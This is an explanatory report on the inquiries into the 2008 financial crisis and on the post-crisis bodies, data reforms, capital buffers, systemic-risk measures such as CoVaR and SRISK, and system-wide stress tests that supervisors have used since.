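The comparison with Europe is good evidence that stricter supervision of individual banks would not have been enough. It is weaker evidence on whether system-wide supervision would have helped, because Turner and the de Larosière Group found that Europe lacked that too.

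Wallison blamed American housing policy, arguing that the government had pushed lenders, above all Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to relax their standards so that more people could own homes. By his count, this led to 27 million subprime and other risky loans, about half of all American mortgages, and he believed there would have been no crisis without them. Hennessey and colleagues replied in effect that housing policy didn't sufficiently explain the crisis, since Britain, Spain and other countries had housing bubbles without that policy. Wallison answered that housing losses in those countries were small when their bubbles burst.

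The commissioners disagreed less than their bitter press conferences suggested. PBS NewsHour (2011) noted in *Financial Crisis Commission Does Strike Some Common Ground* that both parties accepted some of the same root causes. Wallison's argument also fits the other inquiries in one respect. He wrote that few if any investors had understood how many risky loans Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had acquired. If he was right, investors lacked a basic total, whoever was to blame for the loans.

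### Could the banks have seen it coming?

Wallison called the claim that firms had managed risk badly a "hindsight narrative", and wrote that legislators "cannot legislate prescience". The Commission had interviewed hundreds of financial experts, and he doubted that any had been confident enough of a coming crisis to bet real money on it.

Seven supervisory agencies from five countries, working together as the Senior Supervisors Group, sent a long questionnaire to 11 of the world's largest banking and securities firms and met their senior managers in November 2007. *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), which the group published before Lehman failed, reports that some of the firms had identified the main sources of risk as early as mid-2006. Those firms had up to a year to reduce their mortgage holdings, or to buy protection against losses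 on them, while this was still fairly cheap. By the first half of 2007, senior managers at virtually all the firms were discussing the problem, but the holdings were already becoming hard to get out of.

The firms that acted early mostly made better use of what their own staff knew. In a large bank, one department may lend to households while another turns loans into securities, and the lending department is the first to see borrowers miss payments. At some firms that avoided large losses, managers used the lending department's default rates to decide how much risk to take when assembling collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). At other firms, departments did not share this information, so some managers noticed that lending standards were slipping while others kept buying the loans.

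Several firms found that their total exposure to subprime mortgages was larger than they had thought. The total is easy to underestimate. Suppose a firm with capital of 5 has 4 in subprime loans on one desk and 6 in mortgage securities on another, and has promised to finance an outside investment vehicle that holds 10 more. No single manager is responsible for more than half of the exposure, and the vehicle does not appear on the firm's balance sheet. But a 25% loss on the combined 20 would use up the firm's capital.

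Much of the damage came from assets that looked especially safe. Some firms had kept large amounts of "super-senior" CDO slices, which would be the last to lose money. Some estimated the risk of these slices from the price history of triple-A corporate bonds, a very different product with the same rating. John Dugan, the American supervisor of national banks, concluded in *Statement of Comptroller of the Currency John C. Dugan* (2008) that large concentrations are dangerous even if the assets are rated triple-A. Contrary to the IMF's picture of 2006, these holdings left banks with a large share of the risk that securitisation was supposed to have moved elsewhere.

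The study covered only 11 unnamed firms and stopped at the end of 2007. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost the most when they judged whose habits were good, so they may have mistaken some firms' luck for skill. Some firms had seen the risk and decided to accept it, which better information would not have prevented. But the study shows that some firms recognised the danger in mortgages and spent money to reduce it, so Wallison's doubt goes too far.

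Even the better firms, which saw the danger in their own mortgages, did poorly at foreseeing a worldwide panic. The Senior Supervisors Group found that many firms' emergency funding plans were based on the assumption that the worst case would be a loss of confidence in that firm alone. A firm in that position can borrow against its securities or sell them to healthier rivals, but in late 2007 some markets for such borrowing shut down for everyone. The firms that had planned for market-wide trouble underestimated its severity.

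In *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), the same group, now with members from seven countries, wrote that nearly all major global institutions had come under stress and that most had needed some form of assistance. It had also asked 20 large firms to compare their practices with the recommendations made since the crisis began. Most reported that they fully or partly complied. Their supervisors considered these assessments too positive and found that many firms had still not fixed the weaknesses identified in March 2008.

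### Four failures, and what a system-wide supervisor could do about them

Together, the inquiries describe four failures: many firms did not know their own risks, nobody added up the risks of all the firms, nobody had to act on the warnings, and most of the people in charge believed that risk had fallen. A supervisor of the whole system could do much more about some of these failures than others.

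A firm's failure to see its own risks is mainly a problem for its managers and for microprudential supervisors. The firms that did well in 2007 did so by changing how their departments worked together, which an outside body cannot easily arrange. A system-wide supervisor could help a little by asking every bank for its total exposure to American mortgages on the same date, because a bank that could not answer would learn that it did not know its own exposure. But good risk management at each firm would not have been enough. A bank that sold its mortgage securities in 2006 protected itself but left the same risk in the system, perhaps with a buyer who understood it less well.

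Adding up total exposure across firms is the job that best suits a system-wide supervisor, because no bank can see its rivals' books. In 2006 such a supervisor would have needed to know who owned securities backed by subprime mortgages, who had promised to cover losses on them, and how much of their funding was borrowed overnight. It would have needed authority over more than banks, because AIG was an insurer and separate vehicles held many of the securities. Turner therefore wanted authorities to be able to demand information from unregulated firms such as hedge funds. A system-wide supervisor would also have needed figures from abroad, which supervisors had been slow to share.

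Whether a supervisor can get its warnings acted on depends on its powers. One that could only publish its concerns would be in the same position as the Bank of England before 2008. The FSA set out stronger arrangements. Under one, the Bank would send its analysis to the FSA, which would have to explain what it had done in response. Under another, the Bank could order the FSA to act if the two could not agree. Either would have closed the gap that Tucker called "underlap". Neither would guarantee action, since a regulator may not use its powers, as happened with the Federal Reserve's clear authority over mortgage standards. Governments later gave new bodies different combinations of these powers.

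A shared false belief is the hardest of the four to correct, because the supervisor may hold it too. In 2006 the IMF drew on its broad knowledge of the world's financial systems to endorse the mistaken belief. A powerful central supervisor could do harm by persuading every bank to adopt the same wrong view, much as a single "best practice" in risk management makes banks react alike. Turner suggested inviting outside academics to challenge the conventional wisdom, although the IMF's experience suggests that staff can hear contrary arguments and dismiss them.

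Better figures could have corrected part of the belief. A count of who held the super-senior slices would have done much to show whether banks had really passed their mortgage risk to others. But many investors also assumed that house prices would not fall across the whole United States at once. A supervisor with complete records of every bank's holdings could have calculated the losses from such a fall, but only if someone had thought it likely enough to justify the calculation.

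## Who was told to watch the whole financial system after 2008, and with what powers?

Between 2009 and 2013, governments set up new bodies to look for the shared risks that supervisors had missed. The four that became especially important can all publish warnings, but they differ greatly in what they can find out and whom they can order to act.

| Body | What it can see | What it can say | What it can compel |
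|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board (international, 2009) | What its members agree to share | Standards, reviews of members, a yearly list of systemic banks | Nothing |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council (US, 2010) | Regulators' data, plus data its research office can demand from firms | Recommendations to regulators | Federal Reserve supervision of a nonbank |
| European Systemic Risk Board (EU, 2010) | Mostly totals supplied by other authorities | Warnings, and recommendations to "act or explain" | An explanation |
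| Financial Policy Committee (UK, 2013) | The Bank of England's data on banks and insurers, and other regulators' data | Recommendations to anyone | A capital buffer, and action by two regulators on listed subjects |

### Four bodies with unequal powers

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009 to replace a weaker forum. The FSB's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and its charter gives it no legal power over them. Its *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary* (2026), on making international payments cheaper and faster, says that progress depends on "effective jurisdictional implementation", meaning that each country has to do the work itself. The FSB's influence comes mainly from its membership, since the officials who agree to a standard in its meetings often run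 the agencies that would apply it at home.

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and most of the other voting members head federal financial regulators. The council is small, with a budget of $9.3 million for fiscal year 2027, according to the Treasury notice *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026). It can recommend that a regulator tighten the rules for an activity, and the regulator must do so or explain in writing why not. In 2012 the council proposed such recommendations for money market funds after the Securities and Exchange Commission failed to agree on reforms. The commission then wrote its own rules, and the council never issued final recommendations.

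The same law set up the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury to supply the council with data and analysis. The office can demand data from financial firms, by subpoena if necessary. In principle, this gives American officials the kind of information they lacked about Lehman's contracts in August 2008.

The EU created the European Systemic Risk Board on the de Larosière Group's advice. The president of the European Central Bank chairs it, and the governors of the EU's national central banks have votes. It can warn a government or regulator of a danger, or recommend a remedy. Whoever receives a recommendation must act on it or justify not acting, and the board can report an inadequate answer to the EU's governments. In 2016 it warned eight countries about household debt and house prices. In 2019 it judged that the danger remained in six of them and issued recommendations. The three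 years between the warnings and the recommendations show how slowly a body that relies on persuasion can move, although some of the countries had taken measures in the meantime.

Britain gave its Financial Policy Committee more power. The committee can direct the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial markets and consumer lending, to use tools that Parliament has approved. These include limits on mortgages relative to income or house value, and the leverage ratio. In 2015 it directed the Prudential Regulation Authority to hold the largest banks to a minimum leverage ratio. A single committee now has both the duty to look for risks and the power to make regulators act on some of them, which closes the "underlap" Paul Tucker described.

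The committee more often uses recommendations, which the two regulators must either follow or explain why they haven't. In 2014 it recommended that they limit loans of at least 4.5 times the borrower's income to 15% of new mortgages, and they did. It also publishes its view of the whole system twice a year. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in November that the financing of AI investment was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and was increasing the links between financial firms.

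### Data for seeing across firms

When Lehman failed, its trading partners had to work out how much the group owed them. The group had nearly 3,000 legal entities, and different firms had recorded them under different names and codes. If one bank reports a loan to "Lehman Brothers International (Europe)" and another reports a loan to "LBIE", a computer that adds up the banks' exposures may treat these as two borrowers. The legal entity identifier solves this by giving each entity a single 20-character code to be used in every database. The Financial Stability Board led its creation, and more than two million entities have one.

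The records also name an entity's parent company, defined as the company that includes the entity in its consolidated accounts. If a bank promised to finance an investment vehicle but didn't count it as a subsidiary, the vehicle would have a code but no recorded link to the bank. Accounting rules are stricter than in 2007, but a supervisor still needs to know about such promises as well as ownership.

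AIG's promises to cover losses on mortgage securities were privately negotiated derivatives, so nobody could add up how much protection each firm had sold. In 2009 the G20 leaders agreed that firms should report such contracts to trade repositories, which are central databases for regulators. An authority can now search these databases for everyone who has sold protection on one borrower.

Regulators still have an incomplete view of derivatives. Firms report to several repositories under differing national rules, and some laws restrict sharing the records abroad. In the EU, both parties report each contract, and their reports do not always match. A derivative may also offset a loss elsewhere in the firm, so a record of the contract alone doesn't show how much the firm could lose.

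Regulators also knew little about hedge funds before the crisis. Since 2012, American hedge fund managers above a certain size have had to report their funds' borrowing and broad types of investment confidentially on Form PF, and the council can use the data. EU countries introduced similar reporting. The regular reports arrive weeks after the date they describe, while a fire sale can take days. The American rules also exempt family offices, which invest a single family's wealth and may trade much like hedge funds.

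Hedge funds do some of their borrowing through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, a fund sells a bond and promises to buy it back soon, often the next day, at a slightly higher price, so the deal works like a loan secured by the bond. Part of the large American repo market consists of private deals between two firms, and for years regulators had no regular data on them. In 2024, 14 years after it was created, the Office of Financial Research adopted a rule that requires large participants to report these deals daily.

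Even with all these sources, authorities still partly depend on what traders tell them. In its November 2026 report, the Bank of England cited "market intelligence" for its view that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had helped push up French government bond yields. It also noted that many of these funds follow similar strategies in several countries. No single authority receives a prompt record of all their positions, so none can easily estimate how much they would sell together.

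### A buffer for booms

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that a country can require from banks when risk is building up, and release when losses arrive. In 2010 the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors agree on international standards, published a guide for setting it. The guide starts with total lending to households and businesses as a percentage of annual GDP. The difference between this ratio and its long-run trend is the credit-to-GDP gap, which had tended to widen in the years before past banking crises.

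The suggested buffer is 0% of risk-weighted assets when the gap is 2 percentage points or less and 2.5% when it is 10 or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If lending is 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 percentage points. That is halfway between 2 points, where the buffer starts, and 10 points, where it reaches its maximum of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, so the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with risk-weighted assets of 60 would need another 0.75 of capital.

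The buffer helps when the authority releases it. Suppose this bank must have capital of 10% of its risk-weighted assets, including the 1.25%, and has exactly the 6 it needs for assets of 60. It loses 0.75 in a recession, leaving 5.25. If the requirement stays at 10%, 5.25 supports only 52.5 of risk-weighted assets, so the bank must raise new capital or shrink by an eighth. If the authority cuts the buffer to zero, the requirement drops to 8.75%, and 5.25 is exactly enough for 60. The bank can keep lending and does not have to join other banks in a fire sale.

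The guide has weaknesses, and the Basel Committee told authorities to combine it with their own judgement. The gap widens when GDP falls, so the formula can suggest a higher capital requirement in a recession. A long credit boom also raises the trend. After the boom ends, lending can grow for years before it exceeds the trend again, and the guide suggests no buffer in the meantime.

The Financial Policy Committee has moved away from the formula. It cut Britain's buffer rate from 1% to 0% in March 2020, as the pandemic began, and raised it in steps to 2% by July 2023. It treats 2% as the neutral rate, for times when risk is neither high nor low, so that it has a buffer to release even if a crisis arrives without a credit boom. It kept this policy when it finished a review of bank capital in November 2026. But Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026)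 reports that the Prudential Regulation Authority will consider lower minimum requirements on domestic lending to offset the neutral buffer. Together, the proposals would lower the major banks' requirements for Tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind, by about half a percentage point in normal times.

That would align the requirements with the committee's benchmark of around 13% of risk-weighted assets, which it had cut in December 2025 from around 14%. The committee warned that going much further "would risk financial instability", according to Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026). The plan would reduce the total capital banks are required to hold but make more of it releasable.

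Other countries have used the buffer differently. The Federal Reserve has been able to impose one since 2016 but left it at 0% for at least the first nine years. In the euro area, national authorities set the rate, and the European Central Bank can raise it but not lower it. A bank's own rate is an average of the rates in the countries where it lends. If half of its relevant lending is in a country with a 2% buffer and half in a country with none, its buffer is 1%.

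### A surcharge for systemic banks

The countercyclical buffer deals with how risk builds up over time. Regulators deal with how risk is distributed among banks by requiring extra capital from those whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. The Basel Committee designed the scoring formula, the FSB publishes the resulting list each year, and national regulators impose the surcharge. From 2011 to 2025 the list had between 28 and 30 banks.

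The formula compares each bank with the total for a worldwide sample of large banks in five equally weighted categories. A hypothetical bank might have these shares:

| Category | What it covers | Bank's share |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total assets and other exposures | 3% |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from financial firms, and securities issued | 3% |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of securities, underwriting and trading | 9%, capped at 5% |
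| Complexity | Private derivatives, hard-to-value assets and securities held for trading or sale | 2% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts across borders | 2% |

With the cap, the average is 3%. Each hundredth of a percentage point counts as one point, so the bank scores 300. The surcharge starts at 1% of risk-weighted assets for 130 points and rises by half a percentage point for every further 100 points, to 2.5% at 430, then to 3.5% at 530. This bank's surcharge is therefore 1.5%.

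Substitutability is how easily other firms could take over a bank's services if it stopped providing them. In November 1985 a software fault left the Bank of New York unable to pass on government securities it was handling for other firms. Securities kept arriving and the bank had to pay for them, but it could not deliver them to the buyers and collect payment. The bank had not made bad loans, but it had to borrow about $23 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve. Its customers could not switch to another bank that afternoon.

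The formula only approximates this, because it counts how much of a service a bank provides, not how long its customers would need to replace it. The cap weakens it further, because a bank that already provides 5% of these services can take on more without raising its score in this category. Without the cap, the example bank would score 380 and have a surcharge of 2%. The Basel Committee added the cap because the category was affecting some banks' scores more than it had intended, and kept it after a review in 2018. The Federal Reserve's 2015 surcharge rule added a second formula for American banks, which replaces substitutability with a measure of how much they rely on short-term funding.

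Scores based on market share also leave out some of the risks that supervisors overlooked before 2008. If every bank in the sample doubled in size, their scores would not change. The formula also does not compare what the banks own. Fifty medium-sized banks with identical mortgage portfolios could all score too low for a surcharge, even though they might all fail together.

### Designating a nonbank

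AIG was an insurer, so rules for banks would not have covered most of its business. The Dodd-Frank Act therefore lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council designate a nonbank for supervision by the Federal Reserve, which then sets standards for it. The council can do this if the company's distress, or the nature of its activities, could threaten American financial stability. Two thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury secretary.

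The council designated AIG, the lender GE Capital and the insurer Prudential Financial in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge struck down its designation, partly because the council had not considered what the designation would cost MetLife or how likely the company was to get into financial trouble. The council released GE Capital in 2016 after the company shrank, then AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018.

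In 2019, under the first Trump administration, the Financial Stability Oversight Council adopted guidance that made designation a last resort. It would first ask regulators to deal with risky activities, wherever they took place. It would designate a company only if that failed and the expected benefits justified the costs, given how likely the company was to get into trouble. Under President Biden, its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) removed these conditions so that the council could respond to a threat from any source with whichever power suited that threat.

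The change did not lead to new designations during the period audited. *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight, 2026) found that the council selected no company for designation from December 2019 to July 2024. Its designations committee was supposed to meet every quarter but never met. The auditors did not think this had stopped the council from doing its job, because other committees were watching for risks. They suggested that the designations committee meet only when a company is under review.

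In March 2026, under the second Trump administration, the council voted to propose restoring most of the 2019 approach. The proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), would also raise the threshold for a threat from "substantially" impairing the financial system's ability to support the economy to impairing that ability enough to cause "severe damage", and would treat rules that hold back economic growth as a possible risk to financial stability. In July the council was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The Treasury's notice of the September meeting lists votes only on the budget and earlier minutes. The 2023 guidance stays in place until the council adopts a final version.

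There is a good case for starting with activities. If many small funds hold the same assets and borrow in the same way, designating one of them does little about their common exposure. Companies that escape designation can also keep offering the same products without the extra costs, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) notes in its account of the guidance. But the council would then begin with its weakest powers, since regulators can decline its recommendations. The proposal adds a procedure for the council to write to a regulator about a risk and ask what it plans to do by a set date. This might make inaction more visible, but the council still could not order the regulator to act.

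The cost-benefit test is harder to defend when nobody can estimate the chance of failure well. Suppose a company's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, and supervision would halve the chance of it at a cost of $1 billion a year. If the chance is 1% a year, supervision saves an expected $2.5 billion a year, but if it is 0.2%, the saving is only $0.5 billion, less than supervision costs. In 2006 few analysts would have given AIG even the lower figure. The proposal partly addresses this by having the council assess a company assuming a weak economy and widespread financial stress, and by not requiring its distress to be likely. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, a joint letter with two other advocacy groups, objects that the changes would make it harder to designate firms that pose a risk.

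## How do supervisors measure and stress test a whole financial system?

The bodies that governments set up after 2008 can see more firms' figures than earlier supervisors could, but adding up those figures does not show how the system would behave in a crisis. Suppose three pension funds each report that they could borrow £10 billion from a bank in an emergency. If all three are counting on the same bank, and it would lend only £10 billion in total, the combined figure of £30 billion overstates the available credit by £20 billion. Each fund has reported honestly, and none of them could notice the mistake.

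White raised this problem in *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004), while he was an official at the Bank for International Settlements. The IMF and others were compiling new indicators of financial health, but these were mostly aggregated from data about individual firms. They did not show which firms held which risks, or how firms' reactions to each other could turn one kind of risk into another. White saw a similar gap in large banks' own stress tests. A bank usually found that it could survive most single shocks, but it rarely considered what would happen if other large firms had the same exposures and reacted in the same way at the same time.

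Some researchers have tried to fill this gap with share prices, which are public and change every day. Supervisors have relied more on hypothetical crises, calculating what firms would lose or asking firms what they would do.

### Delta-CoVaR: the system's risk when one firm is in distress

A bank's value at risk (VaR) takes no account of what happens to other banks. Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, therefore estimate the VaR of the whole financial system under two conditions, and call the difference delta-CoVaR:

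ΔCoVaR = (system's VaR when the firm is in distress) − (system's VaR when the firm is in its median state)

A firm is in distress when its loss equals its own VaR. Its median state is its middle result, with half of all weeks better and half worse.

In the simplest version, a researcher uses past data to estimate *b*, the amount the system's VaR rises for each extra percentage point that the firm loses. Delta-CoVaR is *b* times the gap between the firm's VaR and its median loss. If a bank has a weekly VaR of 12%, a median loss of zero and a *b* of 0.3, its delta-CoVaR is 3.6 percentage points. So if the system's VaR is 5% when the bank is in its median state, it is 8.6% when the bank is in distress. Another bank with the same VaR and median loss but a *b* of 0.1 would have a delta-CoVaR of only 1.2 points, a difference that a supervisor who looked only at VaR would miss.

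A firm may have a high delta-CoVaR because its losses spread to other firms (contagion) or because it shares an exposure with them. The measure does not show which, and a supervisor would need to know, because limiting loans between banks does little about a common exposure.

### SRISK: the capital a firm would lack in a crash

Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, reverse the direction. They assume that the whole stock market has crashed, which they define as a fall of more than 10% in a month, and estimate how much capital each firm would then lack:

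SRISK = *kD* − (1 − *k*)(1 − LRMES)*E*

- *D* is the firm's debt, as recorded in its accounts.
- *E* is its equity, meaning the total market value of its shares.
- *k* is the share of its assets that the firm should fund with equity. Brownlees and Engle use 8%.
- LRMES, or long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the average percentage that the firm's shares would lose in the crash.

For a bank with debts of 900 and equity of 100, whose shares would lose 40% in a crash, the first term is 8% of 900, or 72. The second is 0.92 × 0.6 × 100, or 55.2. SRISK is the difference, 16.8.

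The same result follows from the bank's balance sheet. Before the crash, the bank has assets of 1,000 and equity of 100, which is more than the 80 it needs. In the crash, its equity falls to 60 and its assets to 960. It now needs equity of 76.8, which is 8% of 960, so it is 16.8 short.

LRMES is the hard part to estimate because crashes are rare. Brownlees and Engle fit a statistical model to past share prices, letting volatility and correlation change from day to day. They use it to simulate many possible months, keep those in which the market falls by more than 10%, and average the firm's losses across those months. They then add up SRISK across all firms to estimate what a government would have to spend to rescue the system. Firms with a surplus count as zero, since a healthy bank's spare capital is unlikely to reach a failing one during a crisis.

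A Federal Reserve staff note (2020) points out that SRISK still tends to be too low. Suppose the bank's shares would lose either 10% or 30% in a crash, with equal probability. With the smaller loss, the bank has a surplus of 10.8, and with the larger one it is 7.6 short. The formula uses the average loss of 20%, which gives a surplus of 1.6, so the bank appears to need no extra capital. But it has a 50% chance of being 7.6 short, so its average shortfall is 3.8. The staff proposed a version that corrects this.

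Brownlees and Engle's SRISK measure, calculated with data from the first quarter of 2005, ranks Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the largest contributors to systemic risk. By the end of September 2008, all of these except Morgan Stanley had failed or needed a government-backed rescue. Pre-crisis SRISK also helps predict which firms later received capital from the Federal Reserve, even after allowing for firm size. But Brownlees and Engle designed the measure knowing how the crisis had gone, so these results are a weaker test than a forecast published in 2005 would have been.

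### Disagreement and false calm

The choice of measure affects which banks look dangerous. When Brownlees and Engle compared their SRISK ranking with rankings from other measures, most of the correlations were positive but modest. They see this as a sign that SRISK captures something the others miss, since it accounts for a firm's size and debts as well as how its shares move. A regulator who wants to require extra capital from the most dangerous banks would therefore choose different banks depending on the measure.

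Researchers can also get very different results from the same measure. In *Model Risk of Risk Models*, Danielsson, James and colleagues (2014) applied six common forecasting techniques to the shares of large American financial firms from 1970 to 2012. For each share on each day, they divided the highest estimate of VaR by the lowest. The average ratio was 2.26, and the typical company's ratio peaked at 7.62. The estimates were mostly close in calm periods and furthest apart in crises. The same was true of their estimates of CoVaR and of marginal expected shortfall, the basis of SRISK.

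Disagreement on this scale could determine whether a bank seems to need capital. The example bank would have a surplus of 1.6 if one technique put its LRMES at 20%, but a shortfall of 21.4 if another put it at 45%.

Danielsson and colleagues suspect two causes. Crises are rare, so the data contain few of them, and the techniques leave out endogenous risk, the risk that market participants create themselves. They also found that a firm's delta-CoVaR moves over time almost exactly in line with its VaR. The simple formula implies this, because if *b* and the median loss stay the same, only the firm's VaR can change the result. Delta-CoVaR can still distinguish between firms, but it may add little to VaR as a warning over time, and VaR was low just before the crisis.

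SRISK can also understate risk in a boom, when share prices rise and volatility falls. If the example bank's equity rises from 100 to 130 and its estimated LRMES drops from 40% to 30%, its shortfall of 16.8 becomes a surplus of 11.7, although its debts have not changed. White had warned that share prices and credit spreads are most likely to be too optimistic when dangerous imbalances are growing. Although SRISK had identified dangerous firms early, it was late to show that the danger was growing. Brownlees and Engle themselves report that it showed the system's capital position starting to erode in July 2007, a month after the Bear Stearns hedge funds collapsed.

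Adrian and Brunnermeier answer this objection by forecasting future delta-CoVaR from conditions that tend to worsen during a boom, including leverage, reliance on short-term funding and rapidly rising asset prices. They calculate that their forecast from the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the delta-CoVaR that followed in the crisis. The forecast is useful, but it predicts their own measure and not actual losses. Supervisors also watch slower signals that do not depend on share prices, such as the credit-to-GDP gap.

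How accurate a risk measure needs to be depends on what supervisors use it for. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2015), in *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk*, argue that a regulator should ideally have proof beyond reasonable doubt before raising a bank's capital requirement for creating systemic risk. They found that estimation error alone makes it impossible to identify the most dangerous banks reliably. This is a strong argument against setting surcharges directly from delta-CoVaR or SRISK, but a weaker one against using them to decide which banks to examine first, since a mistake there wastes only some of the examiners' time.

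### The American stress test of 2009

A stress test depends less on market prices, because supervisors choose the crisis to simulate and can use confidential data. In February 2009, when investors doubted whether many American banks were solvent, US supervisors began testing the 19 largest, which held about two thirds of the banking system's assets.

The supervisors gave all 19 banks the same two scenarios for 2009 and 2010. In the harsher one, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, house prices fell by a further 22% that year, and unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010. Each bank estimated its losses on every main type of loan and security, and the income available to absorb them. More than 150 supervisors, economists and analysts compared the estimates across banks and adjusted those that looked too optimistic. The comparison helped because an examiner at one bank could not easily tell whether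 its forecast for credit card losses was unusually low.

The supervisors concluded that the 19 banks could lose about $600 billion over the two years. Ten of them needed to raise a total of $75 billion to still have adequate capital at the end. Bank of America needed $34 billion of that.

Supervisors normally keep such findings secret, but in May 2009 they published the results for each bank. The Treasury had promised to provide capital to any bank that could not raise enough from investors. Most of the ten soon raised the money privately, and only the car lender GMAC needed more from the government. Ben Bernanke, who then led the Federal Reserve, later called the test a turning point in the crisis. The Treasury's promise probably mattered as much as the published results, since announcing a shortfall that nobody would fill could have started a run.

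The harsh scenario was wrong in both directions. Unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the 8.9% the supervisors had assumed, while house prices fell much less than the assumed 22%. The results were still useful because they gave investors comparable figures for all the banks. A scenario can do more harm if it leaves out the main danger, as American scenarios did before rising interest rates helped bring down Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

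The 2009 test also had the gap White had described. It applied a common shock to 19 banks and added up their losses, but it did not model how one bank's forced sales would hurt another. It covered no hedge funds or pension funds.

### Asking banks and nonbanks how they would react

In June 2023 the Bank of England launched the system-wide exploratory scenario, an exercise to find out how firms' reactions would affect each other. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. The Bank of England (2024) described the exercise as the first of its kind in the world.

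The scenario covered ten working days. Rising geopolitical tension caused government and corporate bond prices to fall suddenly, and a medium-sized hedge fund defaulted. In the first round, nonbanks calculated their daily losses and explained how they would respond, while banks stated which clients they would lend to and how many bonds they would buy. The Bank of England then compared the answers. In the second round, it told participants what it had found, worsened the conditions to reflect their combined reactions, and let them reconsider.

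The fall in prices led to margin calls, which are demands for cash or securities as protection against losses on a trade. Nonbanks had to meet about £94 billion of them. They met most of their needs by pledging bonds they already owned, but some also planned to borrow against bonds through repos.

These plans conflicted. More than half of the fund managers saw extra repo borrowing as a way to meet urgent cash needs, but over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks would have renewed nearly all their existing repo loans but increased them for fewer than one in five of the nonbank clients in the exercise.

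Fund managers didn't know how the banks they hoped to borrow from would treat their funds in a crisis, and a bank that would refuse a client didn't know whether other banks would too. The Bank of England could see the problem only because it had answers from both. The refusals did limited damage in this scenario because few nonbanks urgently needed the loans. If more had needed them, some might have had to sell bonds into a falling market.

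The plans conflicted more seriously in the market for sterling corporate bonds. Many British pension schemes invest in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to hold more government bonds. After meeting margin calls, the LDI funds would ask pension schemes for about £16.5 billion to rebuild the funds' safety buffers. Many schemes had already agreed which assets they would sell, whatever the price, to raise such money, and these often included corporate bonds.

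Insurers, other funds and some banks also wanted to sell, bringing total orders to roughly £7.5 billion. Banks were willing to take only about £4 billion onto their books, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. The Bank of England concluded that the market could suddenly become illiquid and that prices would then have to fall quickly to attract buyers. It did not find that those price falls would set off large further sales, as they would in a full fire-sale spiral.

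Participants also misjudged how much initial margin they would owe to central counterparties, the firms that stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it. Among the banks and other firms that deal directly with central counterparties, the median estimate was nine times the central counterparties' figure. These firms had assumed that margin would rise by as much as in recent crises, but the central counterparties' models already included those crises, so another one would raise margin by less. The mistake made firms too cautious, but the same method could leave them short of cash in a crisis unlike the recent ones.

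### How much depends on the scenario

Like any stress test, a system-wide test covers only the scenario that the supervisor chooses. Its results also depend on the day it starts. The Bank of England used firms' positions on 31 October 2023 and found that the market for gilts (British government bonds) could just about cope. In the test, nonbanks sold about £4.7 billion, and total sales used up 70% of the amount that banks were willing to absorb without charging more. Another £0.5 billion of sales, all in long-dated gilts, would have used up the rest.

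By late 2024 that result was out of date. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market when the exercise began, but had since become net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10% in a similar shock, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts. That would more than double the sales in the exercise and exhaust the banks' willingness to buy.

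The Bank of England accepts that its results are a poor forecast of what a similar shock would do. It argues that the exercise is most useful for learning how firms behave and interact, and that these lessons apply to other scenarios. The repo finding only partly supports that second claim. Banks refused to lend mainly because they worried that clients might default, which would happen in many crises. But the Bank had written a hedge fund's default into the scenario, which made them worry more.

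What firms say they would do also differs from what they would do under pressure. The Bank checked the answers against its own model and questioned firms whose plans differed from their behaviour in past crises. Firms had less reason to make themselves look good because the Bank was not grading them individually. Even so, the Bank warned that banks might be more cautious about buying bonds in a real crisis, which would make its results too optimistic.

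The Bank's second exercise deals with a slower crisis in private markets, where funds buy companies or lend to them without using public exchanges. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a five-year global recession in which the British economy shrinks by 4%, interest rates reach 7% and British share prices fall by 35%. The 46 participants include banks, pension funds, insurers and managers of private funds. Since these funds value their assets infrequently, one aim is to find out whether lenders, investors and fund managers disagree about what the same assets would be worth in a crisis. The participants again have two rounds to respond, and the Bank plans to publish its final report in 2027.

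The scenario includes a fall in the value of AI companies. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, indicates that the Bank is considering AI as the main subject of its next exercise, although it had not decided as of October. One concern among Bank officials is that AI trading agents might respond to a shock in similar ways and make it worse.

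## Which crises since 2008 took the new overseers by surprise?

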